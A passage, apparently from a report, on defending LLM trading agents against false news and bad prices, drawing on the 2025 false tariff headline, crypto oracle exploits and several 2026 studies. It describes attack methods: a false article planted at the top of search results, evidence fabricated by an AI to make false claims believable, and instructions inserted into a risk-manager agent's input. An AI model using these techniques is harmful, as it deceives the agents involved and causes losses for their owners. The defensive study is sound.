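0.25 × (0.8 / 0.6) = 0.33

The probability rises only from 20% to 25%. The outlet still picks up true stories as reliably as before, but it repeats so many false ones that its report is only weak evidence that the arrest happened.

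The error grows with each copy that an agent counts as a separate source. If three outlets each investigated the story themselves, the agent could multiply the odds by 16 three times, raising the probability from 20% to 99.9%. But if all three automatically reprint whatever the first post says, they would carry the story whether or not it was true, so their combined likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%.

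An outlet's silence is also evidence, though usually weak at first. If the careful outlet has had time to publish and hasn't, the odds fall to 0.25 × (0.2 / 0.95), or a probability of about 5%. In the first minute, it might have published only 10% of true stories and 1% of false ones, so its silence would lower the probability only from 20% to about 19%.

These numbers are invented. To get real ones, an owner would have to log past reports and record which outlets carried those that proved false. The estimates would be rough, because dramatic false reports are rare. Outlets may also copy each other more when prices are moving fast and people want an explanation.

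### How a false tariff headline reached Reuters

By the morning of 7 April 2025, US shares had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs. At about 8:30 in New York, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide. According to a headline less than two hours later, Hassett had said that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

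CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) traces the headline's path. In *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause* (2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek describes the first price rise and the denials.

| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with about 1,000 followers, posts the headline |
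| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an X account with more than 800,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, posts it too |
| 10:14 | The website ForexLive warns that the source is unclear |
| 10:15 | CNBC anchors read the headline on air, and an on-screen banner follows within a minute |
| 10:19 | Reuters sends out an alert, citing CNBC |
| 10:33 | A CNBC reporter says the White House press secretary has called the story "fake news" |
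| 10:38 | A White House account on X denies it |
| 12:28 | Reuters withdraws its alert |

The market's value swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to Dow Jones figures in NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025). An agent that waited for Reuters would have missed the main move and still received a false confirmation.

By 10:20 an agent could have found the headline on two X accounts, CNBC and Reuters, with no sign that any of them had confirmed it. Reuters credited CNBC, so an agent that checked the credit would have had reason to count the two as one source. CNBC's own source was harder to trace. The channel named none on air, and afterwards told NPR only that it had shown unconfirmed information in a banner.

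Some of the apparent confirmation was circular. The people behind the Walter Bloomberg account decided the headline must be credible partly because the market was moving, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Czopek. CNBC mentioned the headline to explain the same movement. When NBC News asked the person behind Hammer Capital for a source, they pointed to a Reuters headline published nine minutes after their own post. They also said trading desks had been circulating the claim since 10:09. The origin of the claim remains unknown.

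An agent could have checked the Fox interview, which contained no such statement, but this would not have settled the claim because Hassett might have spoken to someone else later. ForexLive's warning was also useful, but a program that only counted articles mentioning a tariff pause would have counted it as further support.

The agent has to record where each outlet says it got the claim, and count origins instead of outlets. Software can group articles that credit the same source or share the same wording. Wording is only a clue, because two reporters at one press conference may quote the same sentence, and anyone with a language model can turn one rumour into ten different articles. If an article gives no origin, the cautious choice is to group it with the earliest version of the story, although this will delay some trades on true news.

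The dates of the reports also matter. On 9 April, Trump did announce a 90-day delay for some tariffs on every country except China. An agent that looked up the old headline that evening would have found many genuine reports of a pause, but they were not evidence that Hassett had made the statement attributed to him.

### Agents that trust the first result

Independent sources help only if an agent looks for them and revises its conclusion when they disagree with what it has read. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested this with six OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-5. The researchers generated four imaginary worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and asked 587 questions about them. They dropped questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching. Each model could search and read for up to 100 rounds. In half the runs, the researchers put one false article at the top of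 the first search results and left all the true articles in place.

| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The two smallest models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost no questions correctly in either case. GPT-5 barely searched more when the false article was present, using its tools an average of 6.61 times per question, compared with 6.45 without it. The models remained highly confident in their wrong answers.

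One question asked for the maximum fine, under an invented law, for using an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. At least four articles gave the correct answer, $2.5 million, but the false article gave $8.7 million and cited a nonexistent study. GPT-4o searched once, read only the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence.

In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million. The false article may have prepared GPT-5 for the contradiction by describing $2.5 million as a common mistake based on an early draft of the law. A hoaxer could do the same by writing that the company will deny the arrest.

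The prompt had told the models to be sceptical and to compare several sources, so a similar line in a trading agent's instructions probably won't be enough. A more promising method is to have the model extract the answer from each article without seeing the others, then have ordinary software compare the results. Shah and Ozgur suggest enforcing checks mechanically in this way but did not test it.

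People did far better with the same search tool. On 50 questions from one of the worlds, they scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. They answered each question under both conditions, so some may have remembered an answer from the first time. Even so, their scores show that the search results contained enough information to answer correctly.

Newer models may do better than these six, which all date from 2025 or earlier. An attacker would also find it harder to get a page to the top of the search results than to post on X. But a trading agent's questions, like the ones these models were asked, often concern events too recent for the model to know about from training.

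### Evidence invented to support a false claim

An attacker can also invent the corroboration. In *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 false claims about subjects such as health, technology and sport, then made up evidence for them, such as expert statements and leaked reports. As planner, it drafted the evidence; as reviewer, it looked for conflicts with well-known facts; and as refiner, it rewrote the text to remove them.

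Seven models then rated how far they believed each claim, from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table shows GPT-5's average ratings.

| Type of false claim | No evidence | Invented evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious falsehood | 1.19 | 2.86 |
| Truth mixed with invented details | 1.70 | 3.65 |
| Subtle distortion | 1.94 | 3.91 |

Across all seven models, ratings rose by an average of 93%. In 29% of cases, models also switched from cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, to riskier advice, such as acting immediately, after reading the evidence.

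The quality of the evidence mattered more than its presence. When Wan and colleagues used evidence from an earlier method, GPT-5's rating of the subtle distortions fell slightly, to 1.72.

Human experts also judged 89.5% of the refined evidence credible, so the models were not unusually gullible. A reader who can't check a statement may reasonably give it some weight. But a trading agent goes wrong if it counts an expert's comment, a leaked memo and a witness account as three independent sources when one person wrote them all. Bayes' rule then gives the same inflated probability as it does for three copies of a post.

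Wan and colleagues reduced the effect by having another model read the evidence first and warn the main model if the author seemed to be trying to deceive it. A developer would need to measure how often the warnings make the main model distrust genuine reports.

### Can several agents replace several sources?

Many trading systems divide the work among several agents, which might catch one another's mistakes. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena compared three such designs with a single agent. They tried five kinds of planted text on eight stocks, five times each.

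| Design | How it decides | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One model reads everything and decides | 75% |
| Star | Analysts of fundamentals, technical indicators and sentiment report to an aggregator, which briefs the trader | 9% |
| Linear | A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which briefs the trader | 28% |
| Debate | Three analysts exchange views over two rounds, and the trader reads the whole discussion | 74% |

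These figures use the single agent's baseline decisions. Comparing each multi-agent design with its own baseline instead gives slightly worse results of 10% for the star, 31% for the linear design and 84% for the debate.

The debate failed because all three analysts had read the planted report in the same feed and had no separate knowledge of the event. Two rounds of discussion produced an apparent consensus, and the trader acted on it. Their agreement added no evidence beyond the original report, since they would have been just as likely to agree whether the report was true or false.

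The star's analysts read the same feed. In every run of all three designs, parts of the planted story appeared in the output of at least one agent upstream of the trader. Wang and Saxena attribute the difference to the star's aggregator, which compared the claim with the other analysts' assessments and the genuine indicators, then gave the trader a hedged summary that the trader usually didn't act on.

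That caution could be a weakness when the news is true, because the star would presumably also ignore most genuine reports with the same wording, at least until the share price moved. Wang and Saxena list its false positive rate as about zero, but they measured this on eight ordinary decisions, only one of which was a trade. They did not test it on genuine shocks, so the 9% shows that the star rarely acts on such reports, but not that it can recognise a hoax.

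### Two other tests of multi-agent designs

In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the best design depends on what the attacker wants. They used market data from the first quarter of 2026 for Bitcoin and four large US technology stocks. One analyst studied prices, one studied news and one studied social media, so a false news story reached only one of them directly. The researchers replaced a tenth of the news articles with fabricated ones and counted how often the system made the trade the attacker wanted, excluding days when it would have made that trade anyway.

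With GPT-4.1 as the main model, the results were:

| How the analysts' reports become a decision | False news meant to cause a sale | False news meant to cause a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading each other's, then a decision agent combines them | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Reports pass from one agent to the next | 5.2% | 41.6% |
| One agent reads all three reports and decides | 5.6% | 23.6% |

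Voting was the best defence against false bad news but the worst against false good news. A trade needs two of the three analysts' votes, and on 44.6% of the days in the purchase test, at least one analyst wanted to buy without any false news. One deceived analyst could then complete the majority. When the attacker reached two analysts, the attack's success rate rose to 68.7%.

The method in the table's second row resembles a debate, yet it did well with GPT-4.1. With the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, it was the worst of the four against false bad news, at 29.0%, compared with 4.1% for voting. Na and colleagues suggest that Qwen's analysts spread the false report when they revised their work. Discussion among agents can therefore help or hurt, depending on the model.

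A single agent was more vulnerable than any of the four designs to attacks meant to cause a purchase. With GPT-4.1, these attacks succeeded 70.2% of the time against the single agent and 29.1% to 48.1% of the time against the four designs. These averages include hidden instructions in social media posts and tampering with an analyst's prompt, as well as false news.

The number of changed decisions also didn't predict losses well. Without an attack, majority voting beat holding the assets by 12.3 percentage points over the quarter, the best result of the four. False good news cut that lead by 12.0 points. The single decision agent started with a 5.4-point lead and lost 4.0 points of it.

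In a fuller version of the system, a risk-manager agent made the final decision. Fabricated news led to the trade the attacker wanted on about 20% of days, but inserting an instruction into the risk manager's input did so on 96% to 99%. Extra analysts offer little protection if an attacker can insert instructions into the last agent's input.

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured returns instead of decisions, and reported encouraging results from a narrow test. The agents traded only Apple shares, in November 2021, using first GPT-4o-mini and then Qwen2.5-7B. The attacker put negative claims in 15% to 75% of the social media posts the agents read, and left the news and company data unchanged. The table shows how the attack changed the month's return, in percentage points.

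| Design | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.2 to −6.2 | −4.5 to −5.2 |
| Three analysts and one coordinator | −0.6 to −4.4 | −1.5 to −6.1 |
| Two coordinators that share their views | −0.3 to −2.4 | −1.5 to −2.1 |
| One coordinator looks for good news and one for bad | −0.1 to −1.3 | +0.4 to −0.9 |
| Three coordinators, with more weight on views that agree | +0.1 to −1.1 | +0.2 to −0.8 |

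Sua and colleagues conclude that the single agent is the most fragile design. That was true with GPT-4o-mini, but with Qwen, the design with one coordinator lost more than the single agent when the attacker controlled at least 60% of the posts. The two designs in the last rows held up well with both models.

The single agent saw the same news and company data as the others, so the better designs probably gained from keeping the sources apart. A single agent that reads dozens of hostile posts beside a few news items may be swayed by the number of posts, whereas a coordinator receives one report on the posts and one on the news.

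Apple's shares rose that month, which favoured any design that is slow to react to bad news. Sua and colleagues acknowledge that the results could differ in a long falling market, where a negative story may sometimes match the facts. Their test has the same gap as Wang and Saxena's, because an agent that ignored true warnings would also have scored well.

Giving each analyst its own source comes closer to real corroboration than giving three analysts the same feed, but only if the sources are independent. On 7 April 2025, a social media analyst, a television analyst and a newswire analyst would all have reported the same tariff pause. Wang and Saxena consider agreement between independent feeds a stronger defence than the star design, but they have not tested it.

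## Checking reports and prices against market data

When every outlet repeats one source, as happened on 7 April 2025, an agent may look for independent evidence in market prices, which it already has. For example, a report of an arrest looks suspicious if the share price doesn't move afterwards. But traders who believe a hoax also move the price, so prices aren't always independent of the news. Software errors or manipulation can also make prices wrong, so the agent has to check the price as well as the report.

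### Claims that prices can settle

Price data is most useful for checking claims about prices. With two share prices, software can tell which of the two Hilton headlines is true. It can also calculate technical indicators itself and discard any panel that doesn't match, which would catch the fake panels that Wang and Saxena planted. Developers shouldn't leave this check to the model, since even GPT-5 often acted on a fake panel.

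An arrest contradicts no number the agent has. The agent can only ask whether recent trading makes the report more or less plausible. Liu and colleagues, who built AutoRedTrader to plant altered news, also tested a check of this kind. Before each decision, their software does the following:

1. It takes a window of past closing prices, such as the last 30 trading days, and uses nothing that was unknown at the time of the decision.
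2. It converts the window into six indicators on a common scale.
3. It searches earlier data for windows with similar indicators and looks up what the price did next.
4. It writes a short summary of the current market and these precedents, which the agent reads before it decides to buy, sell or hold.

| Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Price | The adjusted closing price |
| Return | The change since the previous day |
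| Volatility | How much the market has fluctuated over 5 days |
| Drawdown | The deepest fall from a peak within 20 days |
| Trend divergence | The gap between the short-term and long-term trends |
| Anomaly | How far the price departs from its usual pattern |

The summary doesn't label any news as true or false. But the agent may give less weight to a report that demand for Bitcoin has collapsed if the price has climbed steadily for a month and similar climbs in the past usually continued.

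### Sixty days of Bitcoin

With this check, the attack success rate fell from 26.67% to 18.33%. That is a drop from 16 changed decisions to 11 in 60 days of trading one asset, which could easily be due to chance.

The reason for the drop is also unclear. Planted items made up 69% of the news the agent retrieved without the check and 42% with it. The agent may have changed fewer decisions because it read fewer planted items, not because it judged them better. It isn't obvious why a summary of prices would affect which articles an agent retrieves.

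The precedents were probably weak too. Liu and colleagues used two months of Bitcoin prices as evidence, and 60 days contain only 31 different 30-day windows. Each window shares 29 of its days with the next, so a search for similar periods has few distinct ones to compare.

The agent returned 32.3% with the check, compared with 22.3% under the same attack without it and 23.5% with only genuine news. Other results from the same study suggest that the higher return may not reflect a large benefit from the check. Liu and colleagues ran two weaker versions of the attack. Each also happened to change 11 decisions, but the agent returned 21.6% in one and 34.6% in the other. The same number of changed decisions can therefore produce very different returns, depending on which days they fall on and how Bitcoin's price moves afterward.

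Liu and colleagues don't report a run with the check and only genuine news, so it isn't known how often the check would lead an agent to reject a sound trade. This could happen often when the news is a real shock. A month of calm trading data gives no sign of an arrest that happened overnight, and the most similar past months will mostly be calm ones that were followed by more calm.

### When traders believe the hoax

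In a live market, unlike in the Bitcoin test, other traders also read the hoax. If enough of them sell, the price falls, and the drop will seem to confirm the hoax to an agent that checks the price. The people behind the Walter Bloomberg account likewise treated a price move as confirmation of the false tariff headline.

Bayes' rule shows how little such a fall may be worth. Take the post about the chief executive's arrest, which has a 20% chance of being true, and suppose the shares drop 5% within minutes. If a drop like this follows 90% of true reports and 75% of widely read false ones, the odds become

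0.25 × (0.9 / 0.75) = 0.3

The probability has risen only from 20% to 23%. Now suppose that hardly anyone has seen the post, so a drop would follow a false one only 3% of the time:

0.25 × (0.9 / 0.03) = 7.5

The same fall in price now raises the probability to 88%. The figures are invented, but they show why the agent should compare the time of the price move with the time the report first appeared. A hoax is less likely to explain a move that came before the report, but it still could, since share prices began to climb on 7 April before the first known post. Someone who trades ahead of their own hoax would create the same pattern.

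A price that hasn't moved is just as hard to interpret. In the first few seconds, a true report may not have moved the price yet because few people have read it, and this is when the agent has the most to gain by acting. If the price of a heavily traded share still hasn't moved an hour later, traders probably saw the report and either rejected it or already knew what it said.

An agent that waits for the price to confirm every report will trade late on true news and still fall for hoaxes that move the price. The price is more useful for deciding whether a trade is still worth making, since selling can't avoid a fall that has already happened.

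### Distorted prices in TraderBench

All of this assumes that the agent has the right price, and the available evidence on whether a capable model would notice a wrong one isn't encouraging. In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models trade on historical cryptocurrency data, first clean and then distorted in three ways. The first distortion added random errors of about 2% to prices and occasional bursts of false trading volume. The second altered trends and added false breakouts, in which the price seems to leave its usual range. The third planted false signals aimed at common trading rules, such as buying when a short-term average rises above a long-term one.

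Each model received a score out of 100 based on its return, its return relative to risk, its share of winning trades and its deepest loss.

| Model | Clean data | Random errors | False breakouts | Targeted signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
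| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| The other seven | 32.7–33.3 | 32.0–33.9 | 33.0–33.5 | 32.1–34.3 |

The seven models in the last row scored almost the same whatever happened to the data. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models barely traded or just bought and held. If so, they were robust only because they ignored the market. Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length raised its score for looking up financial facts by 26 points but its trading score by only 0.3.

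GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 look better, since they traded actively and their scores hardly fell. But the benchmark measures profit and risk, so a steady score doesn't show that a model noticed anything wrong. GPT-4o scored higher on two of the distorted versions than on clean data. Gemma3-27B had the best score on clean data and lost 28 points when the researchers added random errors. There were only six trading tasks and one run per model, so some of these differences are probably luck.

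### Age limits, medians and averages

Since a developer can't count on the model to notice a bad price, ordinary software should test each quote before the model sees it. The simplest test subtracts the quote's timestamp from the current time and rejects the quote if it is older than a set limit. That limit might be a few seconds for a heavily traded share and several minutes for one that seldom trades.

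The timestamp must show when the exchange produced the price, not when the agent received it. If a supplier resends an old price with a new timestamp, the price will wrongly pass the test. The software also needs a calendar of trading hours. On a Saturday, Friday's close may be the latest price available, but the agent can't trade at it.

A fresh quote can still be wrong, so the software should compare several feeds. Suppose five feeds give these prices for the same share at the same moment:

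100.1, 100.0, 99.9, 100.2, 62.0

The mean of the five feeds' prices is 92.4, a price that no feed reported and at which nobody is trading. The median, the middle value when the prices are put in order, is 100.0. One bad feed out of five can't move the median far, however wrong it is.

This protection works only if the feeds are independent. If three of the five suppliers copy their price from one exchange, and that exchange reports 62.0 by mistake, the median becomes 62.0 and the two correct feeds look wrong. As with news reports, the agent has to count the original sources rather than the suppliers that repeat them.

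Many systems also discard any feed that deviates too far from the others, which can leave them with no price at all. CF Benchmarks' *CALCULATION FAILURE of TrueFi* (2026) reports that on 16 July 2026, prices for the cryptocurrency TrueFi differed so much between exchanges that every exchange breached the error threshold. The software excluded them all and had no price to publish. For a trading agent, a missing price is safer than a wrong one, as long as the program does not trade without a price.

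Another defence is a time-weighted average, which counts each price in proportion to how long it lasted. Suppose a share trades at 100 for 29 minutes of a half-hour window and at 150 for one minute:

(29 × 100 + 1 × 150) / 30 = 101.7

The 50% spike moves the average by less than 2%. But the average responds just as slowly to real news. If the price falls from 100 to 90 and stays there, the average is still 99.7 after one minute and 95 after 15. An agent that used the average as the current price would act as if it could still sell near 100. The average is therefore better for testing whether the latest quote is unusual than for replacing it.

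### The $123.47 shares

At about 6:30 p.m. on 3 July 2017, financial websites showed Amazon and Microsoft losing more than half their value and Apple more than doubling. Fortune (2017) reports that these three companies and several others all appeared at the same price, $123.47. That price was test data, and nobody had traded at it.

Finextra quotes Nasdaq as saying that the UTP, the system that combines quotes and trades for Nasdaq-listed shares, had sent out test data as usual and that other companies had wrongly passed it on. According to Martin, who covered the error for the German broadcaster DW, US media found the false prices on Bloomberg terminals, Google Finance and Yahoo Finance. An agent that compared those three would have found that they agreed, because they had all received the same test data.

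Nasdaq's website had the correct prices, so checking it would have exposed the error. Checking the time would have too, because US exchanges had closed early that day for the Independence Day holiday. UTP Plan's *UTP SIP Transmission Schedule* gives 17:01 as the end of transmissions on such days, about an hour and a half before the false prices appeared. The schedule still warns customers that the live feed may carry unmarked test data outside market hours, although some evening tests moved to separate channels after November 2017.

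### Berkshire Hathaway at $185

A false price during trading hours is more dangerous. On the morning of 3 June 2024, Class A shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, appeared to fall from about $622,000 to about $185 within seconds. The New York Stock Exchange halted trading in them. According to Interactive Brokers' *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024), some of the broker's customers then placed market orders, which buy at whatever price is available, apparently expecting to pay about $185 when trading resumed.

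Trading resumed an hour and three-quarters later at $648,000, and the price climbed to $741,971 in the next 98 seconds. Some customers bought at the peak. The exchange refused to cancel those purchases, so Interactive Brokers took over many of them and lost about $48 million. The exchange did cancel all the erroneous trades at or below $603,718.30, so people who had bought at the low price lost their bargain, as Fortune (2024) reports.

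The fault involved the Consolidated Tape Association, which runs the combined feed of quotes and trades for shares listed in New York. In a notice quoted by The Stack, the association blamed a new software release for wrong price bands, which limit how far a share's price can move before trading pauses. Several websites showing the $185 price wouldn't have been independent sources if they all used this feed.

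Two tests would have protected an agent. A limit on the age of quotes would have rejected the $185 quote long before trading resumed. Even at 9:50, when the quote was fresh, comparing it with the previous close would have shown a fall of 99.97%. A rule that rejects any quote more than 30% from the last close would catch this error and the false prices for Amazon, Microsoft and Apple in 2017. It would also block some real prices, since shares occasionally lose a third of their value in a day.

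### Price oracles and thin markets

Cryptocurrency provides more examples, because programs there have acted on prices without human approval for years. A program on a blockchain can't look up a price itself, so it relies on a price oracle, a service that supplies outside prices. Lending programs use these prices to value collateral, the tokens a borrower deposits to secure a loan. If the collateral is worth too little, the program liquidates the position, which means it lets someone else repay the debt and take the collateral at a discount.

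Anyone who can make a token look more valuable can borrow too much against it. This method still works, and an attacker used it in 2022 against Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency trading platform. CoinLab's *DeFi price oracles explained* puts the size of the attack at $110 million.

In September 2026, an attacker borrowed about $3.5 million from the lending program Nostra against tokens worth roughly $421. According to Rekt's *Nostra* (2026), the attacker created a new market for Nostra's own token, NSTR, with so little money in it that a small purchase raised the quoted price from a fraction of a cent to just over $99. The price oracle averaged that quote with a correct one, producing a price about 8,306 times too high.

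Taking the median wouldn't have helped, because the median of two numbers is their average. Comparing two feeds can show that they disagree, but not which one is right. Nostra's program could still have blocked new loans while the feeds were so far apart, and a third, independent feed would have kept the median close to the true price.

Comparing price feeds helps less when an attacker moves the price everywhere. On 30 August 2026, an attacker drove up the price of TONIC, the token of the lending program Tectonic, and about ten minutes later borrowed $120.4 million against it. The operators of the Cronos blockchain stopped the network and reversed nearly two hours of transactions to recover most of the money. The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) reports that about $9.2 million had already left the network.

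TONIC was thinly traded, so a small order could move its price. The Russian magazine Хакер's *Сеть Cronos была остановлена после взлома протокола Tectonic* (2026) puts its trading volume at about $11,000 a day. As a precaution, Tectonic lent only 20% of the token's value, but 20% of a price inflated a hundredfold is still 20 times the true value. Protos' *Crypto.com-promoted Tectonic forces Cronos to halt, rewind* adds that Tectonic listed only two sources for the price.

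A time-weighted average wouldn't have been enough either. If the price stood at 100 times its normal level for ten minutes of a 30-minute window, the average would be

(20 × 1 + 10 × 100) / 30 = 34

The collateral would still have looked 34 times too valuable. Using an average price makes manipulation more expensive because the attacker has to hold the price up for longer, but in a market this thin, that may cost very little compared with the loan.

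A price from a thin market can also be accurate but misleading. The Defiant's *Pendle Oracle Move Liquidates $36 Million* describes trades in a pool of about $9 million that lowered a token's price by 2.8%. A separate lending market with $52 million in loans used that price, and $36.1 million of positions were liquidated in about 14 minutes. The companies involved said the price feed had worked as designed, and it had, since people were trading at that price. Before relying on a quote, an agent should therefore check how much money is traded at that price and compare it with the amount at stake in the decision.

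### Failures inside the price checks

A safeguard against inflated prices caused a loss at the lending program Aave in March 2026. Its borrowers use wstETH, a token whose exchange rate rises slowly as it earns interest. Aave caps the rate to block a sudden false rise. The cap starts from a past rate and adds the most that the token could have earned since then.

Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains how an update to the cap went wrong. The firm, which managed the setting, wanted to replace the old starting rate of 1.1572 with 1.2282, the correct rate from seven days earlier. But Aave's rules limited increases to 3% every three days, so the rate rose only to 1.1919. The starting date had no such limit and moved to seven days earlier as planned. The software then added seven days' growth to a rate that was much too low, and calculated a cap of 1.1939.

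This was about 2.85% below the true exchange rate, and Aave used the lower figure. The apparent fall triggered about $26 million of liquidations across 34 accounts. A staleness check would have passed the new setting, because its date was as recent as intended, even though the number stored with it didn't match that date. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, a separate review, adds that a newly deployed automated program had made the update. Comparing the new cap with the current exchange rate before activation would have revealed the problem.

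The lending program Vesu had several of the recommended checks. ChainSecurity's *VESU VesuV2 Audit* lists settings for the maximum age of a price, the number of sources and the time window. OpenZeppelin (2025) adds that Pragma, the oracle that supplied Vesu's prices, took the median of several sources. Still, Pragma briefly sent wrong prices on 4 September 2026, and 47 borrowers lost their positions, according to Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026). Vesu said its own software had worked as intended. Checking a price's age and number of sources can't detect every error made by the oracle that combines those sources. A second oracle that didn't share Pragma's data might have detected this one.

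An attacker can also forge the oracle's message. In *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*, White describes an attacker who faked a price update to make a small deposit appear worth billions of dollars. Software has to verify who sent a price before it tests whether the price is plausible.

In February 2026, the lending program Moonwell valued the token cbETH at $1.12 instead of about $2,200. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, and Moonwell's price oracle treated that ratio as a dollar price without multiplying it by the price of ether. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that a developer had written the change with Claude Opus 4.6, and that no test checked whether the resulting price was sensible. Moonwell's monitoring detected the error and stopped new borrowing, but liquidations continued because correcting the oracle required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days.

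## Deciding whether to trade before the check is complete

Tracing a report to its publisher, finding a second source and comparing prices all take time, and other traders act on the same news while the agent checks it. If the report is true, the trade is worth less by the time the agent places it. The agent's owner therefore has to decide how much checking each order needs, and what the agent should do while a claim is unconfirmed.

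### How fast prices absorb news

The gain from trading on news can disappear within seconds. *Warp Speed Price Moves* (Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev, 2024) studied earnings announcements by 50 heavily traded US companies between 2008 and 2020. It simulated a rule that bought shares when the results were good enough to predict a rise, bet on a fall when they were bad enough, and closed the position at 18:30 that day.

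| Delay after the announcement | Average return per trade |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72% |
| 5 seconds | 0.41% |
| 10 seconds | 0.28%, too small to distinguish from chance |

Most of that profit came from the early years. From 2016 on, the rule earned no significant profit at the quoted prices even without a delay, and prices had mostly adjusted within five minutes.

A trading agent loses very little by checking an earnings announcement before it trades, because a program that needs several seconds to read the results has already missed the price move. But companies schedule these announcements, and fast traders are waiting for them. Prices may take longer to reflect an unexpected arrest or news about a thinly traded company. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) examines bets on sports games at Kalshi, a US prediction market. Prices reacted quickly and in the right direction,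 but not far enough, and they drifted for several more minutes. Thin trading slowed the adjustment.

Waiting for a rumour to be confirmed takes days, and by then the average gain has gone. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.57 million articles about roughly 3,000 US stocks, from a news product that one of the authors' companies sells. On the day of a rumour, the share price moved 0.36% in the rumour's direction, after adjusting for the overall market movement. It slipped back 0.09% before the next non-rumour report of the same kind, typically two trading days later, and moved only 0.01% on the day of that report.

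An agent that acted on every rumour wouldn't have earned the full 0.36% either, because that figure includes trading before the article appeared. It might well have lost money on takeover rumours, since those shares moved 0.24% on the day of the rumour and then moved 0.32% in the opposite direction before the follow-up.

A delay mattered less when the news had numbers in it. After news about earnings, dividends, company forecasts and analysts' ratings, stock prices kept drifting in the direction of the news for weeks, relative to those of similar stocks. An agent can probably spend a minute looking up a revenue figure without missing much of that drift.

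### When a check is worth the delay

Take the agent that holds 300 shares and reads about the chief executive's arrest. Suppose that selling at once saves the owner $1,000 if the report is true and costs $600 if it is false, because the price recovers after the sale. The report has a 30% chance of being true. On average, selling at once is worth

0.3 × 1,000 − 0.7 × 600 = −$120

Now suppose the agent can run a check that passes 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones. By the time the check finishes, other sellers have pushed the price down and only 60% of the gain is left, or $600. The loss from a false report is still $600. If the agent sells only when the report passes, the average result is

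0.3 × 0.9 × 600 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 600 = 162 − 42 = +$120

The check turns a losing decision into a profitable one, even though waiting for it loses 40% of the gain. False reports that pass the check cost $42 on average, and true reports that pass would bring in $270 if none of the gain were lost. A much slower check would therefore still be profitable, as long as more than 42 / 270, or about 16%, of the gain remained. Below that, the agent does better not to trade.

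The best choice also depends on p, the probability before checking that the report is true. Selling at once is worth 1,600p − 600 dollars and checking first is worth 600p − 60 dollars, so selling at once is better only if p is above 0.54.

| Chance that the report is true | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Ignore the report |
| 10% to 54% | Check it, and sell if it passes |
| Above 54% | Sell at once |

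Selling at once is profitable on average when the news has more than a 37.5% chance of being true, but checking first earns more until that chance reaches 54%. A slower check lowers the second threshold because less of the gain remains when the check finishes. If only 30% of the gain remained, selling at once would earn more once the chance reached about 43%.

These figures are invented, and the hardest one to estimate is the chance that a report is true. A log of past reports is a better guide than the model's confidence, which stayed high in Shah and Ozgur's test even when the answers were wrong.

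The assumption that the loss stays at $600 can also be wrong. If a hoax has already pushed the price down when the check finishes, the agent would sell near the bottom and lose more when the price recovers. Software should therefore recalculate the gain and loss from the current price after the check, rather than automatically release the agent's earlier order.

### Tying the size of an order to the evidence

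A gate is a rule that lets an order through, shrinks it, delays it or blocks it, depending on the evidence for it. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena propose two gates. One requires more evidence for larger orders, so that no single unverified item can change the account's holdings by more than a set fraction. The other shrinks the order when the agent is less certain of the claim behind it.

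Their test software includes an example that combines the two ideas. It first marks each item "pass", "warn" or "block" according to the item's wording, then gives it a trust score between 0 and 1 based on the agent's market indicators, a table of company names and agreement between sources. The largest change the agent may make to its position is proportional to that score.

| Gate | Status |
|---|---|
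| More evidence for larger orders | Proposed by Wang and Saxena, with no test |
| Order size tied to a trust score | Proposed, with example software but no results |
| Waiting before the trade | They discuss its cost, but neither propose nor test it |
| Confirmation by a person | They discuss its loss, but neither propose nor test it |

They measured only one of their proposed defences, the star design. They expect developers to adopt the size gates first, because these need only one extra verification call and a change to the format of the agent's decisions.

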